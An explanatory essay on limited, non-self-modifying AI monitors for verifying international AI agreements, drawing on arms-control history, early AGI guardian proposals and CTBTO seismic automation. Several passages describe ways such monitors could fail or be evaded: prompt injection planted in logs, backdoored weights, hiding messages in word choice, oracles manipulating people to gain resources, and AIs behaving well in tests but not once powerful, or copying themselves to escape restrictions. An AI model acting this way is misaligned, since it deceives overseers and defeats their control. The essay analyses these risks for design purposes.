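# Limited, non-self-modifying AI systems for monitoring international AI agreements

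## What a limited monitoring AI is and why states might want one

A limited monitoring AI is a proposed AI system that would check whether a state is keeping its side of an international agreement on artificial intelligence. It would have only this job and could not change its own design. In the fullest version of the idea, all the parties would examine and test the system before it starts work, and they would regularly restore it to a stored copy of its original state. The idea draws on arms control, where governments have argued for decades about how much foreign inspectors may see, and on research in AI safety and computer security. Nobody has publicly reported such a system in use under an international AI agreement, but there are proposals, experiments on parts of the problem, and simpler automatic instruments that already operate under nuclear treaties.

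An essay in War on the Rocks, a defence and strategy publication, takes as its test case a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare in advance every AI training run above a set amount of computation. (In training, developers adjust a model's internal numbers using large amounts of data, and the biggest runs use many thousands of specialised chips.) Any undeclared run above that threshold would be a breach. Under the essay's scheme, laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large computing clusters would have to keep tamper-evident records. A jointly controlled secretariat would receive narrow reports of chip use, compare them with chip inventories, and ask for access to a site when the evidence suggested a breach.

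Chinese inspectors checking compliance with an AI agreement in an American data centre would have access to the machines that American companies use to build their most valuable products, and that the military may use for its own work. American inspectors in China would have similar access. If each country checks only itself, the other has little reason to believe the result. A limited AI is one candidate for doing the checking, because both governments could in principle know exactly what it is and control its output.

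Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party complies with an agreement. The prover is the party being checked, and the verifier is the party that checks it. Under a reciprocal agreement, each state is both. A monitor is an AI system or fixed program that does some of the checking. A workload is a job run on AI chips, such as training a model or answering users.

### Transparency against security

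In an article on why arms control is so rare, Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman traced much of the difficulty to verification. The access that lets a state confirm its rival's compliance also shows it where the rival is weak. Vaynman (2021), in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying*, gives the example of an inspector visiting a naval base to look at a battleship. The host worries about everything else the inspector may notice there, and even about the dust he carries away on his shoes. The worry is reasonable, because American and Soviet inspection teams routinely had an intelligence component, which both sides quietly tolerated.

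The argument fits into one inequality. Let $t$ be how much the verifier can see, $t_{\min}$ the least that would expose a serious violation in time, $c(t)$ the security that the prover loses at that level of openness, and $B$ what the prover gains from the agreement. Since $c$ rises with $t$, a deal is possible only if

$$c(t_{\min}) < B$$

holds for every party. Vaynman names three ways in which technology can shift the balance, and each has a place here. Better unilateral monitoring (satellites, for instance) lets a state see more without anyone's consent, so that part of $t$ adds no new cost. Better concealment raises $t_{\min}$. And what she calls demonstrable control, the ability to fix what an instrument collects and to prove it to the other side, lowers $c(t)$. The case for a limited monitoring AI rests almost entirely on demonstrable control.

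A 1963 dispute shows how little room for agreement the inequality can leave. The United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so verification would sometimes require on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev offered three a year and Washington wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, neither number came from a technical expert, and both were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. The two sides also disagreed over inspection procedures and treaty language, and the comprehensive ban failed. The treaty signed later that year left out underground tests, the only category that needed intrusive verification.

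A better instrument would have helped in 1963, but both governments would still have had to decide how much doubt to accept. AI policy has a similar problem. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that democracies can slow their AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough. Nobody had a clear answer, and she concludes that the obstacle to slowing down is at least partly psychological. If she is right, accurate reports on Chinese training runs would remove one reason for anxiety but leave others in place. Monitoring also cannot give a country that expects a lead in AI to become permanent a motive to provide its rival with early warning, however the monitor is designed.

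*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) helps gauge how severe the trade-off is for AI. It compares twenty-four weapons technologies on two properties: distinguishability, meaning how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and integration, meaning how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. Low distinguishability forces verifiers to inspect more closely, and high integration makes each inspection more damaging. Agreements almost never emerged for technologies with both low distinguishability and high integration, such as drones and cyber weapons. States had much more success reaching agreements on long-range ballistic missiles, which are easy to recognise and have few other uses.

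AI computing falls between these cases. A large cluster is a visible industrial site that draws a lot of power, and its chips come from a concentrated supply chain. But the same cluster can serve permitted research, commercial products, intelligence analysis and military programmes, which look alike from outside. To establish that a training run stayed below a threshold, a verifier might want chip inventories, wiring, utilisation figures, network traffic and the training workload. War on the Rocks notes that the verifier could also learn from these how fast a state can mobilise computing power, where the bottlenecks are, which sites do national-security work and how a leading laboratory organises its training.

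The essay therefore calls for filterability, meaning that the prover should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and disclosed, rather than rely on a promise that inspectors will ignore the rest. It says that whether anyone can achieve this for AI computing against a hostile state is still conjecture. Vaynman adds that to prove an instrument collects only what the agreement allows, the verifier may have to reveal how it works, which is awkward if it came from a national intelligence service. A monitor that the parties examine together, and that contains no secret technology, would at least avoid that problem.

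### Four restrictions

A limited AI is an AI system restricted in its task, abilities, access and permitted outputs. For a treaty monitor, the restrictions that matter are these:

- A narrow task. The monitor answers a question that the agreement fixes in advance, such as whether a cluster's records match its owner's declaration. It does not look for other things of interest, and its builders leave out abilities that the question does not call for.
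- No self-modification. The monitor cannot change its own weights, code, instructions or lasting memory while in use.
- Restricted access. It receives the evidence that the parties have agreed on. It has no internet connection and no control over the machines it checks.
- Restricted output. It releases only an agreed kind of answer. A yes or a no carries at most one bit of information, however much secret material went into it; an AI inspector that reads secret code and reports only a verdict is the purest example.

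Restrictions on access and output protect the prover's secrets. The monitor is also barred from modifying itself so that the verifier can keep relying on earlier tests. If the monitor rewrote itself after a test in January, the results would reveal little about its behavior in June. A narrow task helps with both secrecy and reliability, mainly because it makes testing manageable.

Each restriction also has a drawback. A monitor that sees only agreed evidence will never find a secret cluster, because it receives no record of one. States would still need satellites, intelligence services and customs data to look for one. Better training methods also let a developer get a stronger model out of the same computation, so a threshold that made sense when the parties signed can stop making sense even while the monitor checks it correctly. The parties would have to change the threshold themselves.

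A more capable monitoring AI would catch more violations, but it would also draw more inferences that have nothing to do with compliance. War on the Rocks gives examples that apply even to narrow reporting. A series of aggregate figures may reveal when a laboratory runs its experiments, and patterns of chip outages may reveal how reliable a country's computing base is. A rival can store such figures and analyse them years later with better systems. Limiting the monitor's abilities does not solve this completely, since the rival can apply its own AI to whatever the monitor publishes. The parties therefore have to restrict the number and timing of the monitor's answers as well as their content.

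### What a frozen neural network can still do

In older discussions, self-modification usually meant a program rewriting its own source code. A modern AI system is built around a neural network, a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they don't change in ordinary use. But other parts of the system can change. It may keep a file of notes to read later. It follows standing instructions, which an AI agent could edit if it had access to the file containing them. It calls other programs as tools, and it may be able to write new ones. A system with fixed weights that can write its own notes is still self-modifying in the sense that matters to a treaty, because those notes affect its later behaviour.

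In symbols, the monitor's answer in case number $n$ is

$$y_n = f_\theta(p, m_n, x_n),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $p$ for the instructions and tools, $m_n$ for the lasting memory at that moment and $x_n$ for the evidence. Self-modification is any route by which the system's own activity alters $\theta$, $p$ or $m$. Freeze all of them and the answer depends on the evidence alone, apart from whatever randomness the operators allow. The same file in March and in November then gets the same treatment. If the system also carries nothing over from one case to the next, so that $m$ is simply empty, engineers call it stateless.

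A monitor with frozen weights and no memory between cases can still behave in unintended ways. Within a single case, the network adapts to what it reads, and its intermediate notes become part of the input for its next step. A prover could plant text in the logs that the monitor treats as an instruction. If someone hid a flaw in the weights that appears only on a rare input, freezing the weights preserves it. And if the monitor's report on one case is included in the evidence for the next, the report acts as memory, although no part of the system itself has changed.

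Goal drift is a gradual move away from the goal a system was given, through new training, stored memory or a long run of work. Freezing the weights and memory prevents drift through the first two. A long run of work can still cause drift, because in a very long case the network has a great deal of its own output to build on. This is why there is interest in saved states, or checkpoints, which are stored copies of a system's weights, code and settings that its operators can restore. Restoring a checkpoint erases whatever has accumulated since it was saved, but also brings back any flaw the stored copy already had.

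### Detecting, judging and enforcing

Proposals for AI monitors often conflate detection, judging and enforcement. Suppose a company carries out three undeclared runs of $4 \times 10^{25}$ arithmetical operations each, all below the declaration agreement's threshold of $10^{26}$. The monitor detects that the second run began from the final weights of the first, and the third from those of the second. Somebody must then judge whether the three count as one run of $1.2 \times 10^{26}$ operations, and whether the omission was a serious breach or a misreading of the rules. Enforcement is what happens to the company or the country afterwards, from a formal complaint to the end of the agreement.

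A limited monitor is better suited to detecting breaches than to judging them or enforcing the agreement. Judging the three runs means interpreting a treaty in a situation its drafters may not have foreseen, which is hard to reconcile with a narrow, fixed task. Enforcement requires power over the outside world. A monitor that can switch off a data centre no longer has restricted access, and an error or hidden flaw in it becomes far more dangerous. In the War on the Rocks scheme, the parties agree in advance what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences will be, and the secretariat compares records and asks for access.

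Suppose a monitor checks 1,000 runs a year, one of which is a real violation, and that it catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of honest runs. It will raise about ten false alarms a year, and any given alarm will have roughly a one-in-twelve chance of being real. An alarm would therefore be a useful reason to request more records, but it would be far too unreliable to trigger automatic penalties.

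One advantage of a joint monitor over national intelligence is that states can bring its alarms forward to be judged without exposing a secret source, because every party already understands the monitor. Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson, whose research Vaynman cites, found that states hesitate to reveal a violation they have detected when doing so would expose their intelligence capabilities.

### The United States and China in December 2026

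The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI but have not yet accepted any limit on its development that a monitor could check. Their officials held a first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After that month's summit in Washington, both sides announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a further dialogue in November, as Wu reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). The consultant Paul Triolo told the American broadcaster VOA that both countries would first need domestic rules for reporting serious incidents and would then have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. Presidents Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November, and on 20 November Trump announced that they would set up "joint guardrails"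 on AI. He gave no details of their content or timing, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement from the talks includes this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. The next round of the AI dialogue was due on 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Neither government had publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance even with the understanding on military decisions, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to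 keep humans in charge of military AI*.

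## Early proposals for AI guardians that may not rewrite themselves, 2009 to 2014

Between 2009 and 2014, a handful of writers on AI risk worked out most of the ideas behind a limited monitoring AI. Their concern was artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at or above the human level across many fields, including ones that are new to it, rather than chip inventories or training thresholds. They feared an intelligence explosion, in which such systems design their own successors faster than people can supervise. No AGI existed to experiment on, so they produced arguments and design sketches. The guardians they described range from an inspector that may report only treaty violations to an AI in charge of humanity's robots.

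### Machine inspectors that report only violations

Several authors wanted governments to slow AI development so that there would be time to make it safe. Their opponents replied that countries would compete to escape such rules, and some cited the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Carl Shulman's *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009) examined how controlling AI would differ from controlling nuclear weapons. One difference is that AI could help to enforce the rules. According to the survey *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), Shulman noted that narrow AIs and early AGIs could analyse the results of mass surveillance and wiretapping, which might make it easier to ensure that nobody was building anything more advanced. He also argued that AGI would be so destabilising that world leaders might cooperate more than usual.

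As described, the system would be a better tool for analyzing intelligence. A state could run it on intercepts it already has, without asking anyone's permission. The state would learn more about its rivals, but they would be no more willing to open their laboratories.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) considers a future with whole brain emulations, programs that mimic a human brain closely enough to do almost any of its work. Operators could copy an emulation, store it, and restart it from the stored state. Shulman imagines two states that distrust each other, each with a government staffed by copies of a different emulation. They want a treaty to restrict dangerous technology, but it will fail unless someone can inspect for compliance and enforce its terms.

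His solution is a joint team with copies from both sides. The team runs inside an open-source program that protects its members from tampering, and all members can check the incoming sensory feeds. The team observes and tests everyone in both countries for violations. Each member has its own means of alerting the outside world. Messages are public and short, which is meant to prevent codes. The operators return the whole team to saved states at regular intervals.

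Shulman argues that with these precautions, a country could admit the monitors without fearing that their knowledge would help someone attack it, except as punishment for violating the treaty. Because of this exception, the host's secrets are safe only as long as the other parties agree that it is complying.

A little arithmetic shows why the messages have to be short. The Earth's surface is about $5.1 \times 10^{14}$ square metres, so it holds about $5.1 \times 10^{12}$ squares with sides of ten metres. Picking out one of them takes

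$$\log_2(5.1 \times 10^{12}) \approx 42.2$$

bits, or 43 in practice. A disloyal monitor could hide the location of a secret site in the word choices of a single page of prose. With one yes or no a day, the same message would take about six weeks, and a simple code would produce a string of false alarms in full public view.

Shulman's monitors are also openly partisan. Each state has its own inspector in the team, so neither has to certify that the other's inspector has good intentions. Both states do have to trust the program around the team and the narrow channel out of it. Later proposals for a single neutral monitor give up the advantage of separate inspectors, since every party must be satisfied about the goals of the same system.

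Nor does anything forbid these monitors to change. An emulation of a human brain learns as it works, and Shulman acknowledges the fear that copies will develop different values as their experiences differ. His remedy is a short working life. The operators put copies of a saved version through psychological tests and staged situations, and they also observe the emulation's software directly. Fresh copies start with the motives that the tests revealed, and the operators delete them before they can drift far. The scheme depends on emulations that accept deletion, because an ordinary self-interested mind would rather escape. (Hence the superorganisms of the title: groups of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for the group.)

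Sotala and Yampolskiy describe a more general version of the idea, closer to the modern one, in which machine intelligences could serve as trustworthy inspectors with unlimited access. State secrets would be safe because the inspectors could communicate only information about violations. The survey also covers a rival approach by the philosopher Mark Walker, who suggested that surveillance systems could automatically remove private details from what they send but leave in, for instance, pictures of bombs. Sotala and Yampolskiy think this is probably impossible to do well, because researchers have repeatedly identified people in supposedly anonymous data. Their objection is much weaker against Shulman's monitors, which send almost no data.

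Shulman thought many powers could scale up his protocols to form a singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making authority at the top. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discusses whether competing powers might unite by treaty after advanced AI arrives, and whether such a treaty could be enforced. An enforcer strong enough to make every signatory comply would have most of the powers of a world government. States that only want to limit AI training runs would be agreeing to far more than they need if they accepted such an enforcer.

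### Enforcement by whoever is ahead

In a 2011 paper on AI arms races, Shulman and Armstrong assigned control of the enforcing AI differently. They expected an intelligence explosion to turn small leads into enormous ones. The first five nuclear powers first tested bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and those gaps did not let any of them disarm the others. But if AI greatly accelerated research, a delay of only months might leave a rival many generations of technology behind.

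Shulman and Armstrong are pessimistic about verification. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers. Verifying an agreement would therefore require very intrusive monitoring of scientists and machines throughout each country. Punishing violations would also be harder, since a state that secretly set off an intelligence explosion might become strong enough to withstand any sanctions. They suggest that early AI might help with both problems. If the first advanced systems caused no catastrophe and gave some powers a decisive advantage, those powers might use the systems to enforce safety rules on everyone and take the remaining steps slowly.

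This arrangement is very different from a joint inspection team because the weaker states don't have to agree to anything. It therefore doesn't have to meet the condition that every party gain more from the agreement than it loses in security. The enforcer also can't prevent the race, because it exists only after somebody has won. If governments expect the winner to write the rules, they have one more reason to hurry. In Shulman and Armstrong's model of the race, the risk of disaster depends partly on how much safety a competitor can trade for speed and how strongly the competitors want safe AI to come first. A monitor that all parties accept could improve either of these beforehand if it exists while the parties are still roughly equal, but an enforcer that belongs to the winner could not.

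Their view of detection has held up less well, because the largest training runs now need conspicuous sites. Sotala and Yampolskiy had already made part of this point. They cited several authors who expected AGI to be far easier to hide than a nuclear weapons programme, but replied that cutting-edge research tends to require large investments, which even modest surveillance might detect.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

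Ben Goertzel, who designs AGI systems, proposed the most ambitious of these guardians, which he called an AI Nanny. He wanted a "powerful yet limited" AGI to keep the planet under control while people worked out how to bring about a good Singularity, the period of runaway technological change that an intelligence explosion would start. His article *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012) gives the Nanny mildly superhuman intelligence and considers using it either to prevent a Singularity permanently or to delay one until humanity understands the matter better.

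Summaries by Sotala and Yampolskiy, on the Alignment Forum and in GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI* together give its main components:

- general intelligence somewhat above the human level
- a connection to a worldwide surveillance network
- control of humanity's robots
- an inhibition against changing its preset goals
- an inhibition against changing its own general intelligence rapidly
- a mission to help abolish disease, involuntary death and poverty
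- a duty to prevent technologies that would threaten humanity or hinder the Nanny's work
- regard for humanity's extrapolated desires, roughly what people would want if they understood more
- a readiness to reinterpret its goals at human prompting
- a duty to hand over control to a more intelligent AI at a predetermined time

The first inhibition guards against goal drift. The second is meant to keep the Nanny from outgrowing the people supervising it, which could happen even if its goals were perfectly stable. Because the second inhibition forbids only rapid change, the Nanny may still improve itself slowly, unlike a non-self-modifying monitor.

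Both inhibitions are part of the Nanny's motives, and nothing outside the system stops it from acting against them. A treaty monitor whose weights are kept in storage it cannot write to is unable to change them, whatever its motives. Much of the criticism of Goertzel's design does not apply to such a monitor.

The AI's readiness to reinterpret its goals is in tension with its inhibition against changing them. Goertzel's proposal needs that readiness, because otherwise a misunderstanding on the first day would last until the handover. But somebody has to decide which prompts justify a reinterpretation. In a treaty between rivals, a party that could persuade the monitor to read its instructions differently would not need to tamper with its code.

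In work with Joel Pitt that Sotala and Yampolskiy summarise, Goertzel noted that the Nanny would have to come to power ethically, and that it might behave unpredictably despite its designers' best efforts. It might also be easier to build an AGI that improves itself dramatically than to build a constrained one. If so, a careless project would probably finish before there was a Nanny to restrain it.

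A later proposal, *Narrow AI Nanny*, objects that Goertzel's guardian is itself superintelligent and hard to control. It replaces the Nanny with the simplest AI that could do the job, a global surveillance state run on narrow AI, and cites as a precedent a more limited Chinese system for preventing ordinary crime. This removes much of the danger posed by the machine's intelligence but keeps the surveillance state, which most governments would refuse to agree to.

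### Limits on hardware, resources and copying

An AI banned from modifying itself could still become more powerful in other ways. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had argued some years earlier that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with protection against being switched off. He inferred that goal-directed systems would tend to acquire resources, break into other machines, copy themselves and improve their own design, even if their designers did not intend this.

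His Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy (2013) is a response to that list. Developers start with highly constrained systems and use them to help design somewhat more capable ones that are still safe, much as builders use scaffolding to support a stone arch until it can stand on its own. The early systems may run only on specified hardware, use only specified resources, and improve or replicate themselves only within limits. Formal proofs are meant to guarantee that they obey these constraints.

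The constraints on hardware and copying matter as much as the one on self-improvement. Suppose that a system has a fixed design which completes $q$ units of work per hour at normal speed. If $N$ copies run at $s$ times that speed, together they complete

$$W = N \cdot s \cdot q$$

units per hour. Forbidding self-modification fixes only $q$. A thousand copies at ten times the speed do ten thousand times as much work, and nobody has altered a line of code. Omohundro's hardware limit caps $N$ and $s$ as well. It also suits a treaty, because inspectors can count machines much more easily than they can assess a design.

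Sotala and Yampolskiy class Omohundro's early systems as a possible example of an oracle AI, one that only answers questions, and specifically the kind that computes what people ask for and has no goals of its own. Their main doubt is whether anyone would keep oracles limited to answering questions. High-frequency trading programs act within fractions of a second, so a firm that waits for human approval loses money, and Sotala and Yampolskiy expect similar pressure on any useful oracle. The same would apply to a treaty monitor, because if a forbidden training run might finish within days, some government will ask why the monitor that found it can't also stop it.

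Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, later called a related design the "known-algorithm non-self-improving agent". It is a powerful AI that people have built from algorithms they understand, and that does not go on to redesign itself extensively. Its power could come from a very large computer rather than from self-improvement. The other proposals mostly leave the "known-algorithm" condition implicit, but it is a separate requirement, because a system can stay unchanged after launch without anyone understanding it. Modern neural networks meet this condition only in part. Engineers know the training procedure, but they cannot simply read off what a network's billions of weights will make it do. For a treaty monitor, "known algorithm" is probably harder to achieve than "non-self-improving".

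### The argument for forbidding self-modification

Taken together, these proposals support an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. The parties can rely on a guardian only as far as their examination and tests predict what it will do in service.
2. Those results carry over only while the system in service is the one that they examined.
3. A system that can rewrite its goals or design may become a different system faster than the parties can examine it again.
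4. The parties should therefore not let the guardian rewrite itself.

The second and third steps are fairly solid. The first is less certain, because a guardian that cannot rewrite itself can still fail to behave as its makers intended. Shulman and Armstrong warn that many AI systems could appear benevolent during safety tests, when they are weak, and do great harm once they are powerful. They give extensive self-improvement as an example of how a system might become powerful. A ban on self-modification prevents this, but a government can also make a tested system powerful by putting it in charge of an army.

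The conclusion is also a little stronger than the premises. The premises rule out only changes that nobody has examined, so the parties could still approve a new version together and install it themselves. Other designers proposed letting the machine make the change under strict conditions. Sotala and Yampolskiy describe the Gödel machine, which may rewrite any part of itself once it has a formal proof that the rewrite serves its goals, and Goertzel's GOLEM, which accepts only changes that it predicts will serve its original goal better. These designs are attractive for an AI that must adapt as the world changes. For rival states, the plain ban has a practical advantage, because confirming that the running copy is identical to the one they tested is much easier than agreeing that a change is an improvement.

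How the parties impose the ban matters a great deal. Sotala and Yampolskiy collect several objections to restrictions that depend on the AI's own motives. An AGI might treat a restriction as an obstacle to its goal. It might have a second-order desire to lose its reluctance to improve itself, and the stronger desire would eventually win. Or it might follow the rule literally but build a copy of itself without the reluctance. Locking the weights overcomes the first two objections in a simple system, and restricting access to other computers deals with the third.

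Programmed limits might also fail to control a far more intelligent system. According to the survey, most authors agreed that external constraints give people more time to deal with less advanced AGIs but are useless against truly superintelligent ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy still thought that programmed limits could help control less sophisticated AGIs. This counts against the Nanny but is fairly encouraging for a treaty monitor, which would not need to be highly intelligent unless the systems it monitored were.

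### When the fixed goal is wrong

A guardian that cannot change its goal will keep that goal even if it is a bad one. Sotala and Yampolskiy quote an example from Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, in which an AGI has the moral premise that painlessly killing someone who will die in a microsecond anyway, for the sake of some other good, is no crime. The premise sounds harmless until the AGI redefines its units of time so that a thousand years counts as a moment. The wording of the rule hasn't changed, but people never thought to define a microsecond because nobody they knew could be confused about it.

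Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) applied this objection to the Nanny specifically. According to GreaterWrong's summary, they argued that programming a safe Nanny would require solving most, if not all, of the problems involved in programming a Friendly AI, then the term for an AGI that reliably acts in humanity's interest. If they are right, building a Nanny first would not give humanity more time, because anyone able to build it safely could have built the final system instead.

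Goertzel replied that a Nanny may be a necessary evil. He accepted that it would be risky but thought the alternative was worse. His design also includes two remedies for a badly chosen goal. Humans can prompt the Nanny to reinterpret the goal, and the Nanny must give up control by the handover date. Sotala and Yampolskiy weren't sure that the Nanny's goals would be any easier to define than those of a freer AGI, because it would have to stop other AGIs from taking control without harming human interests itself. They concluded that the idea was promising but that it was unclear whether anyone could make it work.

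The objection is much weaker when the goal is small. A monitor that compares chip records with a declaration needs a definition of a violation rather than a theory of human welfare. Goertzel and Pitt pointed out that nobody had drawn a clear line between narrow AI and AGI, so an inspector told to report forbidden AGI research would not have known what to report. A threshold of $10^{26}$ operations is at least definite, and if it is wrong, the harm is limited to a missed training run or a false accusation.

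### Dangerous without any self-modification

The Nanny watches the whole world and controls humanity's robots from its first day. If it misjudges a situation, it can do enormous harm even if its intelligence and goals remain as its designers set them. Much simpler machines have done damage with only speed and direct control over something important, and none of the abilities that worried these authors. Sotala and Yampolskiy mention the stock market "flash crash" of 2010, to which rapid automated trading contributed, and automatic defence systems that have malfunctioned and killed people. In 2007, one such system, a robot cannon, killed nine people and wounded fourteen.

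Restricting a guardian to words helps, but less than one might expect. According to the survey, an oracle, an AI that can only answer questions, might still bias its answers so that people give it more computing power. If its goal were to answer as many questions as possible, it might manipulate people into asking easy ones. A monitor that can only output yes or no has very little room for such persuasion. It can still be wrong, and a wrong yes at a tense moment could do serious harm.

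Dependence is a slower danger. Sotala and Yampolskiy note that an AGI might become impossible to reset or modify once people relied on it, even if it stayed confined. Something similar could happen with a very modest monitor. If it worked so well that two governments dismantled their own means of checking each other, neither could safely switch it off when they began to suspect a fault.

One reply was to have several guardians instead of one. Goertzel and Pitt proposed a community of AGIs of roughly equal intelligence that would police each other, so that the rest could stop any one that went wrong. Sotala and Yampolskiy accepted that this guards against a single failure. It doesn't help if most of the guardians have the same flaw in their programming, and it depends on most of them being safe to begin with. Two monitors from separate design teams would offer more protection than two copies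 of one design, but this would require deciding what to do when they disagree.

### Who controls the guardian

A ban on self-modification does not prevent people from misusing the guardian. It can make misuse easier, because the stability that keeps a treaty monitor following its instructions would also be useful to a dictator. Shulman recognized this risk with emulations. A government could copy one saved state billions of times to staff an army, a bureaucracy and a police force that all held the same views, and regularly replace the copies to keep those views from changing. There might be one such copy for every other resident. He wrote that a state could use this power to enforce a liberal democratic constitution, or to create an "appalling and permanent totalitarianism".

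Shulman and Armstrong raised the same possibility for a country that used an intelligence explosion to establish a lasting national monopoly. This is a weakness of their enforcer, since the power that wins the race also interprets the safety rules. Other states would foresee this and might act first. Sotala and Yampolskiy report the economist James Miller's suggestion that the mere possibility of a rival being close to AGI could trigger a nuclear war. A nation losing the race might consider a first strike worthwhile even if it expected to lose most of its population in the retaliation.

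Goertzel's handover date limits how long the Nanny would rule, but nobody could enforce it against the Nanny or whoever had captured it. Sotala and Yampolskiy called large-scale surveillance ethically problematic and doubted that voters would accept it solely to reduce AGI risk. They still supported regulation in general, because an arms race was among the worst outcomes they could imagine, but admitted it was unclear which form of regulation would work best.

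The most useful reply is Shulman's inspection team, in which each member can raise an alarm independently. Suppose that each of $k$ members independently has probability $p$ of falling under somebody's improper control. The chance that all of them are compromised, so that a violation can go unreported, is $p^k$. With $p = 0.1$, that is 1% for two members and 0.001% for five. The chance that at least one is compromised, and so might raise a false alarm, is $1-(1-p)^k$, which rises from 19% to 41%. Independent alarms therefore make it very hard to silence the team but rather easy to cause a false alarm. Rival states might accept that trade if an alarm leads only to a closer look, but they would be foolish to accept it if the same team commanded the robots.

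## Automated monitoring under nuclear treaties

Nuclear treaty bodies have used automatic monitoring for decades, though these systems are far simpler than the guardians that Shulman and Goertzel imagined. Software in Vienna turns seismic recordings into lists of events that might be nuclear tests. Other software picks out the few minutes of surveillance video in which somebody moved spent fuel. In both cases a person can check the same data and overrule the software. Warhead inspection is harder because the data are secret. Engineers have tried to build a device that measures a warhead's radiation and shows the inspector only a pass or fail light, but no version has won wide acceptance.

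### From a tremor to a bulletin

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, bans all nuclear explosions. It has 188 signatories, according to Africanews' *Experts gather in Namibia for nuclear test verification exercise* (2026), but it is not yet in force. Nine of the 44 states that must ratify it first have not yet done so, according to *Less testing was a choice. So is the future* (2026) by Robert Floyd, head of the treaty's organisation, the CTBTO.

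The CTBTO's monitoring network has 293 certified stations out of a planned 321, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The stations record seismic waves, underwater sound and very low-pitched sound in the air, and they sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. According to Floyd, the network can detect explosions as small as the equivalent of 500 tons of TNT, about 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. It detected every nuclear test that North Korea declared.

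When the ground shakes, nearby stations send their recordings to the International Data Centre in Vienna almost immediately. Software there compares each signal's average strength over a short recent window with its average over a longer one, and counts a sudden jump as a detection. It then measures the detection's time, strength and direction, and how quickly the wave crossed the station's sensors, which roughly indicates how far the wave had travelled. Many detections are local noise or the fading tail of an earlier wave.

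The next step, network processing, works out which detections at different stations came from the same event. Since 2001 a program called Global Association has done this by dividing the Earth's surface into cells and trying the combinations of detections that an event in each cell could have produced. The centre issues a first automatic list of events within about an hour and a half, a second after four hours and a third after six. It uses the first list to decide which recordings to request from its auxiliary stations.

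Human analysts start from the third list. Graham and Le Bras's *Twenty years of IDC Reviewed Event Bulletin (REB) statistics* divides the analysts' work into a first pass, a scan for missed events, a review and a quality check. The analysts correct arrival times, remove events that the software created by mistake, and separate real events that it merged. The resulting Reviewed Event Bulletin goes to the signatories, along with access to the underlying data. The governments then decide for themselves whether an event was a nuclear test.

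This division of labour has continued despite political setbacks. Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, but Floyd told the Russian newspaper Kommersant in November 2026 that Russia hosts 32 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories and still sends their data to Vienna.

### NET-VISA

Global Association has many settings that engineers must tune by hand, and it misses a lot. In 2009 the CTBTO turned to machine-learning researchers for help, and one result was NET-VISA, a program that reasons backwards from detections to the events that probably caused them. If $E$ is a possible set of events and $D$ is everything the stations detected, Bayes' rule gives

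$$P(E \mid D) \propto P(E)\,P(D \mid E).$$

The first factor, the prior, is how plausible the events were before anyone looked at the detections. It comes from ten years of earthquake catalogues, plus a small probability for every other place on Earth, so an explosion in a quiet region never has zero probability. The second factor is how well the events explain the data. For each station, the program has learned how likely the station is to detect an event of a given size at a given distance, and how far its measurements usually differ from the predicted ones. A station that should have detected an event but recorded nothing therefore counts as evidence against it.

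NET-VISA cannot check every possible set of events because there are far too many. It begins by proposing an event for each detection that could be an event's first wave to arrive. It then reassigns detections among the proposed events, tries a hundred random adjustments to each event's location, depth, time and magnitude, and keeps the best. Finally, it deletes any event that explains the detections no better than noise would.

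*Signal-based Bayesian Seismic Monitoring* (Moore and Russell, 2017) reports that NET-VISA missed 60% fewer events than Global Association. Results from normal operation between July 2018 and July 2019 are close to that. NET-VISA found 86.4% of the events in the analysts' final bulletin and Global Association found 69.8%, so the share of missed events fell from about 30% to 14%. More than half of the events on each program's list were not in the bulletin, but some of those were real events too small to meet its criteria. The comparison probably favours Global Association, because the analysts had started from its list.

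A separate test avoids that bias by using 292 events from 2013 that seismologists had located to within five kilometres without relying on the CTBTO's bulletins. NET-VISA found 135 of them, the analysts 126 and Global Association 99. But NET-VISA placed its events 98 kilometres from the true location on average, compared with 21 for the analysts. The treaty limits an on-site inspection to 1,000 square kilometres, equivalent to a circle with a radius of about 18 kilometres. A government could use the automatic list to decide that an event deserved attention, but it would want the analysts' location before sending inspectors.

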